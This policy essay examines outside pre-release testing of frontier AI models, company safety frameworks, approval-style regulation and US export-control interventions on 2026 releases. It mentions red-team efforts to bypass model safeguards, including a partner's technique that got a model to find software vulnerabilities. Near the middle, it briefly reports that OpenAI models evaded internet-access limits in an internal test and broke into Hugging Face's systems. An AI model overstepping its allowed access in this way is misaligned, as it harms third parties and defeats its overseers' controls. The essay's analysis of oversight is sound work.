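The experts' comments are more useful than the letters. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the advisory group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI's doesn't define who decides. But they credited Anthropic for having outsiders review its risk reports and check whether it follows its own procedures.

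According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues had found a similar exception in 2025 in Anthropic's policy, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had already developed an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. An outside reviewer's findings usually affect a release by showing that a model has crossed one of these thresholds. If a company no longer pauses when it discovers this itself, it is unlikely to pause when UK AISI does.

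Frameworks are imperfect evidence of behaviour because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, companies may do more or less than they write down, and the study graded only the texts. OpenAI patched UK AISI's seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent, whether or not its framework required it to, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The texts do show that a reviewer whose warning is ignored will rarely be able to point to a broken promise. This matters legally in California, where a state law, SB 53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. That provision doesn't cover ignoring a reviewer's warning if the framework never committed the developer to act on it.

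### What a late test can still affect

Defenders of early access reply that the critics look at one launch at a time, while reviewers and developers work on a series of similar models. UK AISI prepares before a new model arrives and can reuse tests it built for earlier ones, so a week with the model reflects more than a week's work. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want longer access windows, accept that a short test with existing tools can provide some confidence that a model is below a danger threshold.

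The best evidence for this reply is that UK AISI's attacks on o3 also worked on ChatGPT Agent, so the finding was available before the near-final model. Developers also rely on similarities between models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its latest "new" flagship under its framework, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the evaluations. The two models performed about equally on tests of stealth and the ability to manipulate people. A full review of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have repeated much of the earlier work.

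The resemblance no longer holds when abilities jump, and outside opinions are most valuable for those releases. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Tests designed around a weaker model can show that such a model is stronger but are less likely to show by how much, and a reviewer with a week can't easily build harder ones.

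Defenders also say that a finding too late for one release may be in time for the next. OpenAI, for example, used UK AISI's old attacks to measure its monitors, and the delay can be short because new models arrive every few months. Reviewers have had much of their influence this way. But it is less help to people using the current model, and no help with open-weight models, which the developer can't recall. It also depends on the developer remembering the finding when the next launch approaches, which reviewers can check only if they get access again.

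The reply works best for minor updates. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that ordinary querying of the model may be enough for a small update. When the decision to deploy depends on the result, they propose giving reviewers access to the model's internal computations, comprehensive information about its training and safeguards, and more than 20 business days. They found no outside evaluator that has tried such deep access on a closed model.

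## The view that early access needs a legal power to refuse release

If developers bring in reviewers late and promise little about acting on their findings, one remedy is a law that bars release until a public body approves it. People who want such a law usually accept that UK AISI finds real faults and that developers repair many of them. They object that the developer also decides whether the repairs are good enough. When UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, nobody outside the company had the authority to delay the launch until the testers had a working version. A regulator with the power to refuse release could have required OpenAI to provide that version first.

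### Approval regulation

The usual model for such a law is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and high-risk medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system "approval regulation". Under their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take a further step, such as selling it. This excludes laws that require tests but give nobody a veto, and licences that firms can get without testing.

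The veto and the tests strengthen each other. A firm needs certain results to win approval, so the regulator strongly influences how it tests. The regulator probably also sets a higher standard than the firm would, which gives the firm a reason to test more. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next application. Frontier developers, who release new models every few months, would probably feel the same pressure.

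This would reverse one weakness of voluntary access, under which it is the reviewer who has to stay on good terms with the developer.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that researches data and AI policy, sets out a detailed proposal of this kind. The institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on) with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It judged the models at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that a foundation model is safe before putting it on the market, and their application would include an outside audit. Regulators would learn of large training runs in advance, and critical uses could need separate approval. Regulators could also make developers and hosting companies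 restrict or retire a model that proved harmful after release.

All this would need a much larger public body than UK AISI. The institute compares such a body to the Civil Aviation Authority, which has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has about £90 million and 700 staff. It suggests the larger AI developers could pay part of the cost.

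The institute has continued to make this case. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), its tests for a British AI bill included who decides what "safe" means and how the government could know a system is safe to deploy. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The power to set conditions would be useful even to a regulator that rarely refused a release outright. For example, the regulator could let verified security specialists use a model while the developer repaired a safeguard.

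### What existing laws require

China comes closest to a licence. The European Union relies mainly on powers that it can use after release, and Illinois on yearly audits.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | China: rules on generative AI services | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives information | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration of China | The public, through a published framework, and an auditor retained by the developer |
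| How long before release | Notice within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold; safety report due by release | Before public launch, with no fixed period | No link to release; the audit is annual |
| What they see | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards; on demand, further documents and the model | A security assessment, information about training data, and the service itself | Evidence of whether the developer complies with the law |
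| Whether release must wait | For the developer's own assessment, but not for official approval | Yes, in practice | No |
| What happens on refusal | No refusal before release; afterwards the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The service stays off the public market until it passes | The auditor has no power to refuse |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may receive this notice months before release, but it learns from it how much computing power the developer used and little about whether the model is safe.

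The developer must also assess and reduce the risks. Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, though Meta declined to in 2025. A signatory writes a Model Report, which sets out its risk assessment, test results and safeguards and explains why it considers the release acceptable. It gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but can deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version on time. The AI Office may therefore not see the full case for release until after the public has started using the model.

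The code also commits signatories not to go ahead unless they have found the risks acceptable. This ties the release decision to safety, but the developer writes and applies the criteria.

The code gives outside reviewers a firmer role than most companies' own frameworks do. It requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and for a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access, which can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. In their survey of evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues complain that the code never says what these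 terms mean in practice. They suggest that best practice means ordinary querying with minimal information. If so, a developer could comply while giving its evaluators very little access or information.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 clarified the AI Office's authority over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

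The Commission's power to withdraw a model can influence a release beforehand, because a developer that expects the Commission to act may well consult it before launching. But the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, and a recall order achieves little once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

China's interim measures on generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. It doesn't explicitly require them to do this before launch, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, treats registration as a condition of offering the service to the public. Its officials read the paperwork and test the service.

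The regulator also has numerical standards, set out in a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Many of the risks concern politics, discrimination or commercial wrongdoing, and the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values". China has therefore shown that a state can make public launches wait for approval, but the approval depends mostly on what a model writes. Passing is much weaker evidence about whether the model could help someone break into a power grid.

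By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. It publishes successful registrations but no comparable record of refusals or requested changes, so outsiders can't tell how often the review altered a launch. The measures also exempt research and internal use that don't serve the public in mainland China.

According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Every year they must also retain an independent auditor to check that they comply with these requirements. A developer could release several models between two audits, and it can follow the rules while releasing a dangerous model. However, an auditor on an annual schedule is under less pressure to finish before a launch date.

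### The British debate to December 2026

Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. In October 2025 an MP asked for an assessment of how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect risks to the public. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

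In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker said that waiting to legislate had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker rejected the claims that it was too soon to legislate and that a country must choose between regulation and innovation.

Outside Parliament, Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for adding mandatory testing to Britain's existing approach, in which each sector's regulator deals with AI at the point of use. He points out that most frontier companies have already agreed to voluntary commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which could largely serve as the new rules. On his argument, Parliament would mainly be enforcing commitments that companies have already made, which is a smaller step than creating a new safety standard. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a more drastic measure,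 the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems, so testing before release would not apply to them.

Events in the autumn strengthened the complaint that voluntary access is fragile. Press reports in September said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter that month, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister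 says*).

A British statute would only partly solve this problem. It could bar an American company from selling a model in Britain without submitting it for testing, but it could not make the US government allow the test. If the company then stayed out of the British market, people in Britain would lose a useful product and could still suffer a cyberattack by someone using the model abroad. Britain's leverage depends on how much developers want its customers, and the EU has many more customers.

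The most ambitious official proposal came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This cross-party committee of MPs found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal power to gain access to models or halt their deployment. It praised UK AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

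The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training or testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. Developers would need a new assessment whenever a model's abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially. Keeping the regulator separate would help preserve UK AISI's good relations with developers, which have helped it find faults, because engineers may be less candid with people who can block their launch.

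The government has not gone nearly so far. Narayan's October plans, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, included amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. These reports would help a future regulator learn what goes wrong, but only after the event. Any compulsory scheme would also have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also agents built on it, with their tools, passwords and network access, as eWeek pointed out in August.

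On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. He wants countries to sign an agreement on human control of AI at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). One of his four proposed guardrails would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. But 10 Downing Street's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, describes UK AISI's evaluations as an offer to companies and doesn't mention compulsory testing. In early December 2026 a developer could still release a model in Britain without showing it to the institute.

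### Refusing a release without an agreed standard

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for approval regulation, though they don't judge whether such regulation has worked well for medicines. They think the greatest obstacle may be the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and roughly how to estimate its probability from a trial. Nobody knows whether the worst outcomes from AI can be assigned probabilities, and there may be some that nobody has thought of yet. Attempts to imagine the worst case can also miss it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

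A regulator would also find it harder to define what it was approving with a model than with a drug. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. For similar reasons, the AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks FDA-style approval best suits particular applications, since a regulator can test whether a product works safely for a stated purpose. The group warns that this approach might be unworkable for the underlying models. The Ada Lovelace Institute still wants an approval stage for these models, because a fault in one can spread to every product built on it.

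Supporters can reply that a regulator could refuse some releases without a complete theory of AI risk. If the developer has the burden of proof, the regulator can refuse because evidence is missing or a known fault remains. GPT-5.5 would have been such a case because its repair was unverified. A power limited to such cases would be much narrower than the FDA's and much easier to justify with existing tests.

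The public could read more into an approval than the tests support. UK AISI avoids calling any model safe, but a regulator that licenses a model will seem to be calling it safe. A company could cite the licence after an accident that the regulator had never thought to test for.

### Delay and unequal costs

Compulsory review would probably slow some releases. A full set of UK AISI's tests can take a month or more, and Charnock and colleagues accept that longer evaluations tie up developers' staff and could interfere with release schedules. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the government's October plans but cautioned against "heavy-handed regulation" that would harm British competitiveness.

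According to Carpenter and Ezell, the required experiments add much more to the cost of approval regulation than the official decision does. Frontier developers already run many of the relevant tests, so a regulator could limit the delay by accepting that evidence and checking the important parts. It could also require the full procedure only for large jumps in ability, much as the EU code excuses some models from outside evaluation. The interpretation of "material" changes in the British committee's rule would then matter a great deal, because developers alter their products constantly. A broad reading could overwhelm the regulator with applications, while a narrow one would let important changes through.

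The costs would also fall unevenly. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that expensive compliance could reduce the number of developers and help the large companies that already dominate the market. It suggests lighter requirements and practical support for smaller firms with fewer users. That should protect most start-ups, but it relies on small companies being unable to build dangerous models. Carpenter and Ezell note that better algorithms and cheap modifications of existing models could let many more organisations build one.

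Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms. Officials can watch a handful of companies with large data centres, but they would struggle to find every small laboratory or foreign group that modifies an open-weight model. A developer might also move to a country with weaker rules. That isn't inevitable, since European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation but grew closer to it. But this took decades, and AI developers can move faster than pharmaceutical companies.

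### Models at work before release

A power to refuse release can't prevent harm that happens before a developer applies for approval. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it at once, whereas an unsold drug sits on a shelf. Developers also use their models internally, which an approval requirement for public release would not stop. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

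This objection weakens the case for a licence that applies only at the point of sale, and several proposals already try to address it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes advance notice of training runs, so that a regulator would at least know where to look. The British committee wants controls on internal use and containment, as well as the power to pause training. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the whole company, including its security, internal deployments and safety decisions, overseen by a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They prefer this to relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise and speed.

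Each of these would take outsiders further into a company's daily work than a test before launch does. Regulators would have to decide which experiments need permission, and if they set the threshold too low, engineers would have to wait for officials during ordinary research. There is still a strong case for setting a threshold, because the developer's staff may use a model for months before the public sees it.

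Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first, and the FDA's history supports this approach. A 1906 law let the US government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but general review before marketing came only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and a public crisis. An AI regulator could similarly use registration, incident reports and audits to learn which dangers it can measure and which companies it needs to watch. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that, under this approach, a society may not recover from the disaster that prompts stricter rules.

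## The view that government access in the United States works as an unwritten licence

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that governments were ready to license frontier models. Some observers think the US government has started doing so anyway, without a statute, because developers know that officials can harm a company that releases a model without their agreement. In August 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, accused the Trump administration of concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

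The White House had already denied this in July, after a report that officials had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The official was right about the general law. The disagreement is about how developers behave and why. Most of the evidence comes from two releases in June and July 2026, and in both the government's intervention changed who could use a model and when. None of the fixes credited to UK AISI had visibly done that.

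### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the order's testing programme should be had delayed it for weeks. Much of the order concerns the defence of American computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gives several departments 60 days to develop a secret test and a voluntary procedure for developers.

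The test is a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a set threshold on it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold after consulting White House advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order lists the Commerce Department, home of CAISI, among those to consult on the programme as a whole, but not on the threshold.

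The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered model.

The voluntary procedure has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
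3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply. The full 30 days would give reviewers slightly more time than the 20 business days in the EU's code, and more than nearly all the published testing windows.

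The order has no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but section 3 gives them no power to require fixes or extend the 30 days. Clause 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, repeats the point.

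Clause 3(c) of the order is narrower than the ban on any such requirement that the official described to Axios. It means that section 3 creates no licensing power, but it doesn't affect powers that departments already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Clause 3(c) would therefore probably give little help to a developer facing a restriction under some other law. The Commerce Department imposed such a restriction ten days after Trump signed the order.

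### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations among those who, with Anthropic's own staff, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal attack. In the month before launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

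The government then learned of a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

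Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The National Law Review describes this as the first known case in which the US government applied them to a specific frontier model for national security reasons.

Anthropic complied but disputed the technical basis. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports its later tests of other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government's reasoning is known mainly through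 Anthropic's description.

Anthropic also objected to the process, and in effect asked for a formal licence, or at least for the rules that would come with one. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government worked on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement included the old safeguards, CAISI's tests do not explain why the government had to suspend the model.

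On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. The word "approve" was accurate here, because Anthropic could not restore the model worldwide until the government lifted its order.

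Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell officials about significant bypasses, set aside computing power for government research, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

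### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its own launch while the controls on Anthropic's models were in force. The Information reported that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

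Altman also spoke to Lutnick that Wednesday. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. The same source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the government was taking a heavier hand in general.

The limited preview began on 26 June. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over it. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. If officials approved each customer, they had a power much like a licensing authority's, but they may have had very little if they only received a list.

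OpenAI objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the limits as the strongest path to wide availability within weeks. But it also gave its own reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had not crossed the critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, the company cited the model's jump in ability and the fact that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

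CAISI then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described the June launch as postponed while officials reviewed security risks.

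The public therefore waited 13 days longer than the chosen partners for GPT-5.6. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Axios's reports mention any fault CAISI found in that time, or any change OpenAI made in response. The extra tests may have reassured officials without improving the model.

### What early access did and what the legal threat did

Early access and legal power are easy to confuse in these cases because the same government had both, and CAISI belonged to the same department as the office that issued the directive. But export controls don't depend on early access.

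The government's legal power caused nearly all the visible changes to Fable 5's release. US testers had worked on the safeguards for weeks, and Anthropic launched the model without mentioning any objection from them. Their attacks may have led to repairs before 9 June, but Anthropic doesn't describe any. The report that worried officials came from Amazon. The withdrawal, the new classifier and the promise of expanded access all came after the directive. The directive therefore led to more early access, the opposite of what supporters of voluntary testing usually expect.

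Cooperating beforehand did not protect Anthropic either. It had let the government test its safeguards, but three days after launch a letter without details forced it to withdraw the model. A company with a real licence can point to it when someone reports a fault, and the authority normally has to follow a procedure before revoking it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they need explicit reassurance from officials before launching. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to "approve" GPT-5.6, which would have encouraged that conclusion.

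Early access mattered more for GPT-5.6. Officials had previewed the model, so they knew how capable it was and could ask for limits before the launch. Without that preview, they might have learned of its abilities from customers, as they learned of the Fable bypass from Amazon, and could then have acted only after release.

OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. The directive against its main rival was 12 days old and still in force when Altman spoke to staff, and he must have known that the department could issue another. A Tom's Hardware headline cited a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If so, this was more than a request. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's suspension, and it had its own doubts about the model. A short delay was also a small concession for good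 relations with officials who were still writing the rules. Fear of an export control was probably one motive among several. Because OpenAI agreed, it is not known what officials would have done if it had refused.

The threat is also more limited than a legal power to refuse release would be. The directive restricted foreign nationals, and it removed Fable 5 from the whole market only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order. It would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign staff couldn't use the model, so the threat would remain serious. But the order would do little about a dangerous American user.

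### The August framework

The departments finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, the deadline in Trump's order. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order had called for officials to design it "with AI developers", but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the 4 August briefing.

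*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. Officials told them that the government would not publish the framework.

Outsiders know the contents of the White House's AI vetting plan only from leaks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported an exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Semafor's *View*, the review would focus on top-tier products from US developers. Semafor's sources also expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way. If they are right, the treatment of GPT-5.6 may be a fair guide to the review.

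In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and the right in a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

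### Secrecy, large firms and political favour

The government's framework compares poorly with a drug licence because it is secret. Applicants, patients and rival companies can all read the rules for licensing a drug. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the White House's decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Voluntary participation means little to a company that wasn't briefed and doesn't know the terms.

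Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this complaint most fully. It argues that outside evaluations are mainly meant to tell the public whether a developer's safety claims are sound. A test can't reassure people if they don't know which models it covers, what criteria the evaluators use or whether the evaluators are competent. Critics can suspect favouritism when officials let a model through and a grudge when they restrict one, as with Fable 5, even if the decision was honest.

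The argument about trust is sound, but the framework may have a narrower purpose. Under the order, early access is meant to help the government and infrastructure operators prepare for new hacking abilities. A secret test can serve that purpose well even if the public learns nothing from it about whether a model is safe.

Secrecy may also favour large developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that mostly large companies have read the framework, and that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. A large developer can send engineers to Washington for two weeks to ask officials what they want, while a small one may not know whether its next model is covered, and an investor may hesitate to fund a launch that officials could delay without saying why.

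The exemption for lower-cost open models should spare most small companies from review. But it doesn't help a newcomer whose model is good enough to compete with OpenAI's, and the incumbents' advantage would matter most to such a company. The threshold is classified, so the newcomer would have to ask the government whether its model met it.

The complaint about political discretion is the most serious, because neither the order nor any published rule limits the reasons for which officials may delay a release. They could treat two equally dangerous models differently because one company's chief executive had criticised the president. The fact sheet for the June order says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and the two cases don't prove otherwise. Anthropic had to withdraw its model while OpenAI only had to stage its release, but the government had a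 report of a bypass in Anthropic's case and had asked before launch in OpenAI's. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether those differences explain the treatment.

Discretion can also make officials too lenient. Keven Knight, chief executive of the security company Talion, told ITPro that the United States could not risk limiting Anthropic's models for much longer, because a Chinese company had just launched a platform that mirrored Mythos. An administration worried about China has reasons to want American models on the market. A statutory regulator would face some of that pressure too, but it would have to explain how an approval met a standard.

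The uncertainty also affects customers. Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on models that can disappear from the global market after a grand launch. If they switch to products from other countries, the US government's early access will cover a smaller share of the models in use.

### The security case for discretion

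There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret and flexible. A benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a power company's network probably contains details that would help someone do it. If the exact threshold were published, foreign intelligence services could learn what American officials consider dangerous, and perhaps what the United States can already do. Even Homeland Security Newswire accepts that some details should stay classified.

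A Semafor columnist goes further and argues that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start. If officials see a model's hacking abilities weeks before the public does, they can prepare defences and possibly use the abilities themselves. Like Carpenter and Ezell, the columnist doubts that the science is ready for a safety standard.

The June order contains a more practical version of this argument. It creates a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, every week that only defenders have it gives them time to fix those flaws. Staged release makes sense for such a model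 even if its safeguards are excellent, because a rival or a thief may soon have the same abilities without the safeguards.

Flexibility is also useful while models change so quickly. Officials asked for limits on GPT-5.6 within weeks of the June order, before the framework was complete. A legislature would have needed much longer and might have written a threshold that the next model made obsolete.

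These arguments support classified tests and a period of limited access, but they are a much weaker defence of keeping everything else secret. The government could publish a general definition of a covered model, the steps of the review, the offices that take part and the time they have to respond without disclosing any test questions. It could also give a developer written reasons, in a classified letter if necessary. Anthropic says it received no specifics on 12 June, and there is no obvious security benefit in withholding details of an alleged flaw from the company that has to repair it.

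The head-start argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the government decides nothing. The government needs to see the model early and know the launch date to prepare its defences, but it does not need to choose the customers. Officials who ask for a smaller group of users or a later public launch are influencing the release decision, whatever they call it.

### Releases since July

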